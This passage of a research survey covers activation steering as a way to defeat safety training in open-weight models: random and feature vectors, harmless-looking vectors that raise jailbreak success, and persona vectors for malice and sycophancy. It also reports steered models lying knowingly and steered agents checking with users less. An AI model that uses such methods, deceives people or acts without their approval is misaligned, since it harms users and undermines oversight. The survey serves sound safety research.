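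Wu, Xie and colleagues conclude that steering recognition changes a model's understanding without triggering refusal, but the table supports this only for Llama. Llama produced harmful content with warnings in the other 90.5% of cases where it read a prompt as malicious. Mistral and Qwen nearly always refused in such cases, so their judgment of harm evidently affects whether they refuse. Steering a model to judge prompts as less harmful might therefore work better as an attack on these two models than on Llama, but the test only steered models to judge prompts as more harmful.

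Even without steering, a model can also comply with requests it judges harmful. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied chat models that developers had trained further to reason about mathematics, code or similar subjects. After this training, attack success rates on StrongREJECT rose from below 5% to between 60% and 95% without any jailbreak prompt. Yet the reasoning models labelled 95% to 99% of the same requests unsafe when asked to classify them.

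One of these models, the 7-billion-parameter s1.1, often invented an innocent motive for the user while reasoning, and its internal estimate of the request's harmfulness fell as it did so. Yong and Bach measured this estimate along a direction computed from safety classifications by the Qwen chat model on which s1.1 was based. Adding that direction to s1.1's activations just after the invented motive could restore refusal. The model could comply with a request that it would label unsafe, but its estimate of harm still influenced whether it refused.

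## Random and harmless-looking vectors that weaken refusal

The attacks described so far use vectors computed to suppress refusal or change the model's judgment of harm. Vectors made for other purposes can also weaken refusal, and so can random ones. People who steer an open-weight model for ordinary reasons may therefore undo part of its safety training without noticing. A harmless label on a shared vector is also weak evidence that the vector is safe, even if nobody has deliberately poisoned it. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026), covered in a later section, deals with deliberate poisoning.

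### Random directions and autoencoder features

Korznikov and colleagues tested chat models that refused all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They added each of 1,000 random directions separately to a middle layer while the model responded to every request. For Llama-3.1 8B, they repeated the test with 1,000 sparse autoencoder features from a somewhat later layer. They chose strengths that left general ability almost intact, and Llama lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

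When steered with the random directions, Llama-3.1 8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8% of the time, averaged over all vectors and requests. The features also averaged 4.6% on Llama. The judge model labels incoherent text as safe, so such text does not inflate these figures.

The rate varied widely between requests. On Llama, it was 13% for fraud and deception but only 0.1% each for economic harm and sexual content. If 13% of random directions defeat refusal on a request, someone needs about five tries for an even chance of success, compared with nearly 700 at 0.1%. Still, some random direction defeated refusal on nearly every request. The human check of the judge mentioned earlier used one supposedly harmful response to each of the 100 requests and confirmed all but six as harmful.

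Of the 1,000 features, 817 defeated refusal on at least one request and 353 on at least five. (A figure caption in the same February 2026 version of the paper gives 668 instead of 353, apparently a leftover from an earlier version.) Random directions had a similar effect. In Llama, 387 of 1,000 defeated refusal on at least five requests, and in Qwen 313 did. The most harmful features had innocuous labels such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options". The worst, a feature for modal verbs like "might", defeated refusal on 35 requests.

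It is less clear whether features are worse than random directions. At the same layer and strength, features were 1 to 4 points better at drawing out a harmful answer, but that test used a single request. In the full test the two tied, although the features acted at a later layer, where random directions have less effect. In either case, a label describing a feature's meaning is almost no help in judging whether steering with it is safe.

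A feature that defeated refusal in one category of request was rarely much more likely than average to do so in another. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that screening vectors for safety is impractical. That seems right for certifying a vector as safe but too pessimistic about catching unsafe ones, since 100 requests exposed 817 of the 1,000 features. A vector that defeats refusal on 2% of requests has about a 13% chance of passing a 100-request test, so passing is only weak evidence of safety.

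### Combining 20 random vectors

A single random vector makes a poor attack because it fails on most requests. Korznikov and colleagues made a much better one by averaging 20 random vectors that each worked on the same request, about making a bomb. They chose the steering strength that worked best on that request, then tried random vectors until 20 had drawn a harmful answer, which typically took 100 to 500 attempts. They rescaled the average to a length of one.

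On the other 99 requests, the combined vectors produced about four times as much harmful compliance as random vectors did, averaged over the models tested. Compliance rose from 5.7% to 63.4% in Falcon3 7B and reached 50.4% in Llama-3.1 70B, about double the rate for random vectors. On Qwen2.5 32B, however, the combined vector did worse.

Geometry may explain why averaging helps. Suppose some direction u makes the model more likely to comply with any harmful request. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length one typically has a component of about 0.016 along u, positive or negative. Keeping only the vectors that worked favours those with a positive component. Suppose the 20 vectors kept have an average component of 0.03 along u, a value chosen only for illustration. Their other components point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, so the average vector has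 a length of about 1/√20, or 0.22. Rescaling it to length one raises its component along u to about 0.13. At the same steering strength, it moves the activation more than four times as far along u as the original vectors do on average.

This would also explain why a random vector that works on one request can fail on the next, while a combination of such vectors works on unseen requests. If each random vector has only a small component along u, its success on a particular request depends mostly on its other components, which may not help with the next request. Averaging removes those components and keeps the one the vectors share. The success of the combined vectors on unseen requests is therefore evidence that some shared direction exists, though it does not show which one. Measuring the cosine between the combined vectors and the refusal direction would directly test whether they share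 that direction.

An attacker who has the weights gains little from this method, because ablating the difference-in-means already works on many models.

### Vectors for compliance, formatting and opinions

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied vectors that a developer might add to make a model more useful. They tested Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Google's first-generation Gemma 7B.

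Their compliance vector came from 100 harmless instructions, each paired once with a short refusing opening and once with a short complying one. They took the main axis separating the two sets of activations and pointed it towards complying. Their second vector makes a model answer in JSON. It is the average difference, over 400 examples, between activations for the same requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. While the model writes, the method sets each activation's component along this vector to its average value under a real JSON instruction, much like fixing an autoencoder feature at a chosen value.

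Both vectors did their intended jobs, as these tests on 100 harmless prompts each show:

| Model | Refusals without and with the compliance vector | Valid JSON without and with the JSON vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 9% and 6% | 61% and 74% |
| Llama-3 8B | 2% and 0% | 63% and 69% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% and 1% | 69% and 81% |

Xiong and colleagues then gave the models 400 harmful HarmBench requests with no attack prompt and scored the answers with HarmBench's classifier. Both vectors raised the attack success rate in all three models. The compliance vector raised it from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3 8B, while eliminating only two refusals per hundred harmless prompts. The JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2 7B.

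The compliance vector was built from harmless examples, but it contrasts complying with refusing. This makes it close to a reversed refusal vector, so its effect on harmful requests is unsurprising. The JSON result is more informative because the contrast used to build that vector has nothing to do with safety.

Steering also made the models easier to attack through the prompt. In this setting, the attacker can only send messages to a model that its developer has steered. One attack, Composition-of-Principles, uses a language model to rewrite a request with several persuasive tactics at once. It succeeded on 77% of requests against the unsteered Llama-2 7B, 95% with the compliance vector and 88.75% with the JSON vector. Two other rewriting attacks, PAIR and TAP, also succeeded more often against the steered Llama-2. Those tests covered only 50 requests, so the 4-point increase in PAIR's success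 rate with the JSON vector amounts to two requests.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested a wider range of vectors, steering towards traits and opinions such as self-awareness, sycophancy, openness and opposition to LGBTQ rights, using the paired multiple-choice questions described earlier. They steered six models, which were Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They sent JailbreakBench's harmful requests both as written and inside two attack templates. One template forbids apologies and other refusal phrases, and the other makes the model begin its answer with a set sentence. GPT-4o mini judged each response safe, jailbroken or incomprehensible.

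On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points. With an attack template, many changes exceeded 30 points, and the largest were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50. The larger Qwen models started with lower rates than the smaller ones, but their rates changed more.

A vector's meaning did not reliably predict its effect. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised attack success, as one might expect of traits that make a model more agreeable, but a vector for cooperating with other AI systems lowered it. In the Qwen models, the vector against LGBTQ rights also made the models refuse many more harmless requests, while the self-awareness vector made them refuse fewer. If a vector changes refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, it is probably acting on refusal itself.

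### Whether overlap with refusal is the cause

Li, Fastowski and colleagues attribute the effect to overlap between the steering vectors and the refusal direction. They computed a refusal direction for each model by the method of Arditi and colleagues and measured its cosine with every steering vector. They also measured how quickly each vector changed the attack success rate (ASR) as its multiplier went from −1.5 to 1.5:

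slope = (ASR at 1.5 − ASR at −1.5) / 3

For each model, they then fitted a straight line:

slope = γ₀ + γ₁ × cosine

In five of the six models, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained between 85% and 91% of the variation in slope. Vectors pointing away from the refusal direction raised attack success, while those pointing along it lowered it. In Qwen2.5 14B, γ₁ was about −181, so a cosine 0.1 lower goes with about 18 more points of attack success per unit of multiplier. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no relation. Each fit used few vectors, about nine judging by the correlation and p-value reported for the 3B model.

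Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that steering disrupts the way refusal forms instead of simply suppressing a refusal direction. They compared their 30 most harmful features with the refusal direction in Llama-3.1 8B and found cosines near zero, averaging 0.027. The feature that defeated refusal on 35 requests had a cosine of 0.005, smaller than two random directions would typically have.

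These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. All 30 features had almost no overlap with refusal, so they are evidence that a vector can do harm without much overlap, but not of what happens when overlap is large. The trait vectors varied much more in their overlap, so they are better suited to testing its effect.

The two studies also used different prompts. Li, Fastowski and colleagues based their main fit on the template that dictates the answer's opening, where the relation was clearest. Korznikov and colleagues used no attack templates. On plain requests, the trait vectors changed attack success by an average of only 1.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the model, similar to the effect of random vectors. The large effects that overlap predicts well are mostly changes in how well an attack prompt works.

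Steering strength may matter too, because a push moves an activation along the refusal direction by the push's length times its cosine with that direction. If activations have a length of 100, a push of the same length with a cosine of −0.02 moves the activation 2 units away from refusal and almost 100 units sideways. A push of length 10 with a cosine of −0.3 moves it 3 units away from refusal and less than 10 sideways. These lengths are illustrative, but Korznikov and colleagues used pushes comparable in length to the activation. A large sideways push could disturb the layers that produce refusal even if it barely changes the activation along the refusal direction.

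The best evidence that models differ comes from *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), which tested steering with the same vector in both directions. If overlap were the whole cause, a vector that weakens refusal should strengthen it when reversed. The table shows the change in attack success, in percentage points, under the template that forbids refusal phrases, averaged over three trait vectors.

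| Model | Vector reversed (−1.5) | Vector added (+1.5) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −17.0 | +27.3 | +5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −8.9 | +33.0 | +12 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | +13.2 | +36.7 | +25 |

The last column estimates the part of the effect that does not depend on the vector's sign. It is small in the 7B Qwen model and large in Llama. Llama's rate had little room to fall because it started close to zero, but that does not explain why it rose. Llama-3.1 8B is also the model in which Korznikov and colleagues found no overlap, so their result may partly reflect how easily steering in any direction disrupts this model's refusals.

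Even for trait vectors, overlap with a single refusal direction explains only part of why they weaken refusal. When Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the component along the refusal direction from each vector before adding it, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. The cosine between a trait vector and the refusal direction nevertheless predicts the effect well, perhaps because vectors that overlap with this direction also overlap with other refusal directions, such as those in the cones found by Wollschläger and colleagues. Later layers may also rebuild the removed component.

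Xiong and colleagues suggest another mechanism. If the model detects harm through a score w·x, where w is a direction and x an activation, then adding αv changes the score by α(w·v). A vector could therefore lower a request's harm score without overlapping with the refusal direction. In a two-dimensional t-SNE projection of a late layer, steering with either vector moved about 60% of harmful requests to the harmless side of a boundary. This is weak evidence because t-SNE does not preserve distances or straight boundaries. A better test would compare the harmful features with the harmfulness direction described in the previous section.

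Xiong and colleagues have firmer evidence about when steering has its effect. They compared the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models over a fixed set of 125 harmful answers. The probabilities differed most in the first few tokens and then quickly converged. Because a refusal usually depends on its opening words, almost any vector that disturbs those words could prevent one. That would explain why a formatting vector can weaken refusal, since it can make the answer begin with a bracket instead of an apology.

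Overlap with the refusal direction probably explains most of the differences in how much trait vectors weaken refusal, especially in the Qwen models and when an attack prompt has already weakened it. It does not explain why random vectors and autoencoder features weaken refusal, which they seem to do by disturbing the model more generally. An operator can identify some dangerous vectors by their cosine with the refusal direction, but a cosine near zero does not show that a vector is safe.

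### Removing the safety cost

Li and Kasneci tried to remove whatever makes a benign vector unsafe without first assuming that it is the refusal direction. They learn a direction r̂ of length one and subtract the vector's component along it:

v* = v − r̂(r̂·v)

In its general form, the method then rescales v* to the length of v. This has the same form as directional ablation, but it applies to the steering vector instead of the model's activations. Training adjusts r̂ by gradient descent to restore refusal of harmful requests. The new vector must also keep the intended behaviour close to what the original vector produced, without increasing refusals of harmless requests.

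To measure refusal, they use a small set R of tokens that typically open refusals. For each token s in R, let p(s) be its probability in the unsteered model and q(s) its probability in the steered one. The safety loss on harmful requests averages this quantity over the first four tokens of the answer:

D = Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s))

If the unsteered model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and steering lowers it to 0.3, that token contributes 0.9 × ln 3, or about 0.99. If steering raises it to 0.95, the contribution is about −0.05. Training therefore rewards making refusal more likely than it was in the unsteered model. The limit on false refusals applies the same measure to harmless requests, with p and q exchanged. The limit on behaviour compares the full next-token distributions of the original and cleaned vectors over 16 tokens.

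Balancing three goals usually requires someone to choose weights by hand. Li and Kasneci let the weights adjust themselves by minimising

L(safety) + λₑ(L(effect) − εₑ) + λ_f(L(false refusal) − ε_f)

Each ε is the highest loss tolerated for one limit. When a loss exceeds its ε, the matching λ rises and the next training steps give that limit more weight. When the loss is within its ε, λ falls and training can concentrate on safety.

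They tested vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, the most steerable behaviours available. They trained on plain harmful requests and three attack templates. When testing on JailbreakBench, they also used three attacks that were not in training, including GCG and PAIR. The table shows attack success rates, scored by StrongREJECT's judge and averaged over the three behaviours and seven prompt conditions.

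| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Vector without its refusal-direction component | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Vector without its learned component | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction undid about 45% of the damage in Qwen2.5 14B but only 13% to 15% in the other two models. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of the damage in Llama and took both Qwen models below their unsteered rates. It also helped against attacks that were not used in training. In every combination of model, strength and attack, the average rate was at most 5 points above the unsteered model's.

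Cleaning the vectors preserved most of their steering effect. GPT-based scores of the target behaviour moved 105% as far with the cleaned vectors as with the originals in Qwen2.5 7B, 113% as far in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5 14B. The weakest result was about 75%, when the 14B model was steered towards the behaviour. False refusals on ordinary instructions did not increase overall. On XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding questions, the cleaned Llama vectors caused up to about 4 points more false refusals than the originals, mainly because the originals had reduced false refusals and the cleaned vectors reduced them less.

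Li and Kasneci conclude that a vector's safety cost and its intended effect are largely separable. The results support the practical claim that a vector can keep most of its effect and lose most of its cost. They are less clear about whether training found a harmful component that was already in the vector, because subtracting a freely chosen direction can also add something new. Suppose v = (1, 0), where the second number measures refusal, so v has no effect on refusal. If training chooses r̂ = (0.6, −0.8), the result is

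v* = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, −0.8) = (0.64, 0.48)

The cleaned vector pushes towards refusal. Subtracting one freely chosen direction from v and rescaling can produce any vector that points less than 90 degrees away from v. So the "removal" is more like a search for a new vector near the old one, which could explain why attack success fell below the unsteered rate.

However, the cleaned vector probably doesn't work simply by pushing the model towards refusal. Li and Kasneci trained it in both directions, and a vector that simply pushed towards refusal would push away from it when reversed. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cleaned vectors lowered attack success in both directions under most of the attacks. Training may have found a vector that has little effect on refusal in either direction, or one that affects it nonlinearly.

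Two further experiments show how narrow the solution is. In the first, removing two directions instead of one made the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5 7B slightly safer but cut its effect on behaviour by more than half. The second dropped the limits one at a time while cleaning the corrigibility vector for Llama. The table gives changes from the unsteered model, in percentage points for the two rates and in points on a 10-point scale for behaviour.

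| Version of the vector | Attack success | Behaviour score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| Cleaned, both limits | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| Cleaned, no limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| Cleaned, no limit on behaviour | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Cleaned, no limits | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without the limits, training made the model refuse nearly everything and reversed the intended behaviour. Judged only by its low attack success rate, that vector would have looked like the best one.

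The method takes more work than computing the original vector because it needs gradients, harmful requests and a separate run for each vector. In a preliminary study, Xiong and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of including harmful requests among the examples used to compute the compliance vector. This vector was more robust than the plain one, with and without attack prompts, and still reduced unnecessary refusals. Both remedies depend on an operator who wants the model to stay safe, so neither stops someone from steering a private copy to make it unsafe.

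## Steering towards deception, toxicity and malicious personas

The attacks covered so far make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Steering can also corrupt answers to requests that no model would refuse. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ask models what to do after finding a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. An unsteered model would recommend returning it. A model steered towards malice might recommend keeping the cash, and one steered towards flattery might approve of whatever the user seems inclined to do.

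Attack success rate doesn't fit these attacks because there is no harmful request to comply with, so researchers instead rate the answer for a trait such as malice or dishonesty. The likely victim is the person who asked the question, not someone the user goes on to harm. Wang and Shu's Trojan Activation Attack, covered in a later section, is an attack of this kind that targets truthfulness and toxicity.

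### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi et al., 2025) introduced an automated pipeline that turns a written description of a trait into a persona vector. According to *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi et al., 2026), the pipeline uses five pairs of opposite system prompts and 20 questions that can bring out the trait, a design Bas and Novak later followed. The persona vector is the difference-in-means between the activations for the 100 answers on each side, averaged over all the answer tokens.

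The model does not always follow the prompt, so some pipelines filter the answers before averaging them. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) kept a pair only if a judge model rated the trait answer at 50 or more out of 100 and its opposite below 50. Without a filter, if 30 of 100 "malicious" answers were refusals, the average for malice would be 30% refusal, and the resulting vector would push the model partly towards refusing, which the attacker wants to avoid.

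Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards malice, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), hallucination (making things up) and three harmless personalities. The steered models answered 20 new questions, and GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Steering towards a trait reduced coherence sooner and more steeply than steering away from it. The researchers traced the personas largely to three attention heads in each model, and steering only those heads reduced coherence less.

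Comparisons between steering methods need to hold coherence fixed, as *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does with the traits from *Persona Vectors*. At a coherence score of 80, plain difference-in-means vectors reached average trait scores of 46.1 in Llama-3.2-3B, 49.8 in Llama-3.1-8B and 74.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. Interventions trained to mimic the effect of a prompt reached 91.8, 99.1 and 87.2 in the same models. Results from plain persona vectors may therefore understate what an attacker could do with some extra training.

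The pipeline fails if the model will not adopt the malicious persona. GPT-OSS-20B refused to answer when the system prompt called it evil, so Zeng and colleagues had no malicious answers to average. They instead computed the vector on a public version of the model fine-tuned to prioritize completing requests over honesty and consent, then added it to the original. The original model's refusal to write malicious examples therefore gave it little protection. The malice score peaked at 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4. Scores between 0 and 100 with that average cannot have a standard deviation above 48.6, so most answers must have been either strongly malicious or not malicious at all. When the steered model still refused, its chain of thought had started towards harmful content and then returned to its safety policy.

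A vector's effect can also depend on the persona the model is already playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tested one direction under two personas. With a system prompt for an evil persona, steering raised the average evilness rating from 3.14 to 4.9, on a scale that starts at 1. Under the default assistant persona, the same direction left the rating at 1.02. Harmful compliance rose from 0% to 95% under the evil persona but reached only 45% under the assistant persona. The direction amplified whichever persona was active, so testing only the default persona would have underestimated the danger.

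Steering towards two traits at once is less reliable than steering towards one. Zeng and colleagues added vectors for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits to Qwen3-8B. Of the 120 pairs in which the model showed neither trait strongly by default, only 35 produced both traits at close to full strength. In 40 pairs, each trait weakened the other.

### Small pushes at sensitive points

Strong steering damages text, so Xu, Abaimov and colleagues (2025), in *Steering in the Shadows*, looked for places in the model where weak steering has a large effect. They argue that part of the residual stream amplifies small, well-aimed changes, and that the effect grows as the model continues from its own altered text. Their attack limits the total steering strength and concentrates it on the layers and tokens that respond most. They report large shifts in malice, hallucination, sycophancy and sentiment across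 several open-weight models, while the text stayed highly coherent and the models kept their general capabilities.

MMLU scores are weak evidence that steered text is coherent. Izawa and colleagues found that scores stayed within 0.5% of normal for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. Steered models can evidently still choose answer letters about as well as normal when they can no longer write a coherent paragraph. The coherence result matters more, because users are unlikely to notice steering in fluent text. For example, a product summary whose sentiment has been steered to be slightly too favourable contains nothing that a safety classifier would flag.

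### Are harmful traits "primitive" drives?

Bas and Novak, whose data-size experiment appeared earlier, retitled their study *What Can We Actually Steer?* in a January 2026 revision. Its main experiment compares steering with prompting across the same 50 behaviours, grouped into five categories. The prompt simply tells the model who it is and then asks the question. The average trait scores for four of the categories were:

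| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The misalignment category includes sycophancy, deception, manipulation, hallucination and "dark" traits such as narcissism. Steering showed the largest gains over prompting on hallucination (more than 60 points), power seeking and sycophancy. In their discussion, Bas and Novak also count deception among the most steerable behaviours and suggest that such behaviours are "primitive" drives in the model. Hallucinating only requires a change of tendency, whereas playing Marie Curie requires facts that a vector cannot supply.

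The distinction between facts and tendencies is plausible, but it doesn't single out harmful traits. Under steering, personality traits scored almost 20 points higher than misalignment behaviours, which averaged only 1.9 points above prompting. If hallucination gained 60 points over that baseline, the other misalignment behaviours must have scored lower on average with steering than with prompting. Psychopathy did so on Llama. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, misalignment behaviours peaked lower and faded sooner than archetypes and formatting habits.

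A large gain over prompting can also mean that prompting worked badly. On a scale that ends at 100, a gain of 60 requires a prompted score of 40 or less. Models are trained not to make things up, so a weak response to an instruction to do so is unsurprising. Steering may look strong on hallucination mainly because it does not depend on the model following an instruction.

Some of the gain may also come from damage to the text. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 with prompting, and relevance was 44.0, compared with around 80. Answers that stray from the question often contain unfounded claims, which a judge may count as hallucinations. Izawa and colleagues' coherence score also rewards the absence of hallucinations, so it can overlap with the hallucination score by definition.

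Zeng and colleagues offer another explanation, based on tests of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 on it and steering added no more than 10 points. All nine traits for carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. The largest gains were in traits that the models' default behaviour excludes, and hyperbole gained the most in both. Exaggeration is not a primitive drive, but a model trained to be measured has plenty of room to exaggerate. A low starting score is not enough by itself, because the standard method also failed to amplify four of the general traits in GPT-OSS-20B that were not natural.

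Zeng and colleagues included no random vectors for comparison, and Bas and Novak describe none. This matters because a sufficiently hard push in any direction can change a trait score. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested this while trying to reduce sycophancy in two larger models. They measured

s = ln p(answer that agrees with the user) − ln p(other answer)

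and compared vectors for sceptical roles, such as a devil's advocate, with ten random vectors at the same strength. In Gemma 2 27B, random vectors lowered s by only 0.15 on average, and the role vectors' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond that. In Qwen 3 32B, random vectors lowered s by 0.76, and the role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond them. Part of the effect in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model at all. Steering towards agreeable roles did not reliably increase sycophancy in either model, which is awkward for the idea of a drive that a vector simply turns up.

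*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when the differences between paired examples point in a consistent direction, and when the positive and negative activations are well separated. Bas and Novak found no relation between separation and how well steering works. However, their analysis compares trait scores for the positive and negative examples, so it may not measure the distance between activations.

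Even if these explanations are correct, someone with the weights can still amplify sycophancy or fabrication with little effort. Calling the amplified behavior a "drive" is a much stronger claim, because a drive would make the model pursue something across situations, and a judge's ratings of separate answers cannot show that.

### False answers and knowing lies

A steered model can say something false without deceiving anyone. In an informal test, the forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* subtracts the activation at "hawk" from the activation at "owl" and adds the difference to Gemma 3 models while asking what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). If the model answers "owl", the push towards that word fully explains the error. False statements produced by hallucination vectors may not be deceptive either, because a model that makes up a date may not have learned the correct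 one.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, separate the two cases with probabilities:

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth, given an intent to lie)

The intent comes from the prompt, which may tell the model to lie outright or give it a reason to, such as selling a product at any cost. Under the second formula alone, ignorance would also count as lying. Huan and colleagues therefore tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions that it got wrong less than 10% of the time when asked normally and more than 90% of the time when told to lie.

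The model appeared to prepare its lies at the template tokens that follow the question. Huan and colleagues converted intermediate activations there into next-word predictions and found candidate lies, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced prompted lying to its ordinary error rate. The model therefore still had the knowledge and could use it, but this doesn't show that it represented the truth while it was lying. Some of the important attention ran from the template tokens to words such as "lie" in the prompt, so blocking it may simply have made the model miss the instruction. Huan and colleagues also derived a lying vector from 200 contrasting prompt pairs. It can make the model lie more or less, though their main aim was to make the model more honest.

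In *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025), Wang, Zhang and Sun used steering to make QwQ-32B, a 2025 reasoning model from Alibaba, lie more often. They collected its activations on statements about cities, animals, companies and other subjects under two prompts, only one of which threatened the model with deletion if it revealed the truth. The steering vector was the main axis of the differences between the two sets of activations. When they added it under a third prompt, which told the model that it could always choose to lie or be honest, the share of lies rose from 0% to 40%. Another 8% of answers broke the required yes-or-no format.

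Wang and colleagues describe this as deception without explicit prompts, but the prompt explicitly permits lying. The 40% figure also does not establish that the lies were deliberate. A model that could no longer tell true from false would guess, and with 8% of answers invalid, guessing would make about 46% of all answers wrong.

The written reasoning is better evidence. In one published example, the model recalls that Nestlé has its headquarters in Switzerland, decides that the prompt calls for a lie, and confirms that the headquarters is in Mexico. The system prompt also contained the correct answer, so the model had little need to recall it. In other cases the reasoning settled on the honest answer, but the final answer was still false. This could be concealment, or steering could have changed the last words after the reasoning had ended. Wang and colleagues do not count how many lies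 followed each pattern.

Their second experiment gave the model a role with a secret, such as a prison guard who smuggles contraband, and asked questions that might expose it. Another language model scored how deceptive the answers were, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.70 without steering, 0.83 when they steered away from honesty and 0.59 when they steered towards it. A plain instruction to be honest gave 0.53. Steering therefore had a modest effect in a setting that already invited deception.

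### Evidence that the model represents the truth

Researchers usually look for a model's representation of truth by training a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False". The probes predicted the answer well whatever the instructions, including instructions to lie. The paper infers that the factual signal survives and that only the choice of words changes late in the network, but it acknowledges that the probes cannot prove this causally. Because the probes predict the answer even when the model is told to lie, they track the answer and not necessarily the facts.

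*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) analyses this ambiguity. Let T be +1 if the true answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no", and let O be the same for the model's answer. In honest texts, O always equals T, so probes that read T, O or their average all identify the true answer perfectly. When the model lies, O equals −T, so the first probe is always right, the second is always wrong, and the third reads zero.

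A probe that fails on lies may therefore have learned O from the start, so its failure does not show that T has disappeared. Training on honest and deceptive texts together addresses this problem. In the study's experiments, probes trained only on cooperative contexts still recovered the true answer in the middle layers and reversed only in later ones. This is better evidence that the truth and the lie can both be present in one run.

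*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses another check. Before the conversation begins, it tests whether an agent can work out what a customer is entitled to. It then tracks an internal signal for that entitlement under honest prompts and prompts that encourage deception. The signal was similar under both at the customer's question, but lower at the final decision when the prompt encouraged deception. The study does not claim that this signal is a belief or that it causes the lie.

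Asking the model afterwards what it knew is less informative. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the answer may reflect what the model favours when asked rather than anything it held earlier.

Almost all of this evidence concerns lies produced by prompting. Lies produced by steering are harder to study because the added vector can directly change a probe's output, regardless of what the model represents. A fair test would use a neutral prompt that doesn't mention lying, probe for the truth before the layer where steering begins, and compare the probe's output after that layer with its output under random vectors of the same length. Until someone runs this test, the written reasoning of QwQ-32B is the most direct evidence that steering can make a model state something it represents as false.

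### Long conversations and actions with tools

An instruction given once at the start of a conversation loses influence as the conversation grows. In principle, a vector that the attacker adds at every token avoids this problem. *DIAL* (2026), which trains a model to follow a steered concept at adjustable levels, compared steering with a first-turn prompt over ten turns. The steered model's concept score fell from 1.13 at turn 2 to 0.69 at turn 10, while an unsteered model scored about 0.16. On an overall measure at turn 10, steering scored 0.75 and the prompt scored 0.25. Training on longer conversations kept the overall score for steering between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. *DIAL* used a trained method and tested ordinary concepts, so a plain persona vector for malice might fade faster.

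Models can also drift from their usual assistant character without any steering. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) had GPT-5 play the user in conversations with Qwen 3 32B and tracked this drift in Qwen's activations. The activations stayed close to the assistant character in conversations about coding and writing, but moved much further away in those about emotional problems or AI self-awareness. A malicious vector might have a stronger effect in conversations that cause drift, especially if it amplifies the active persona, though this is a guess.

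Steering changes decisions as well as wording. Sun and Zhang steered Qwen2.5-7B towards altruism in one-shot economic games. When the model could share $100 with another player, the average gift rose from $15 to $55. But the model's words and actions did not always change together. In a game about compensating someone for past harm, altruism ratings tripled at high steering strength while the amount offered rose by only half. Steering towards forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving in several games but choose less forgiving actions.

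Steering against altruism, which matters more for an attacker, had a weaker and less predictable effect than steering towards it. Weak steering made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger steering increased its offers in two of the games. Trait scores based on text alone could therefore overstate or understate the harm a steered agent would do.

The clearest evidence on models that use tools comes from *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), which steered a model with vectors for five traits, including autonomy and deference. The autonomy vector raised the share of tool calls that executed code from 0% to 48%, and with the tool-use vector, 88% of calls were web searches. Every vector, including the one for deference, mainly made the model more autonomous and less inclined to check with the user. The vectors for persistence and for judging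 risk affected autonomy more than twice as strongly as their own traits. Someone who installs a vector for a harmless working style could therefore get an agent that asks permission less often.

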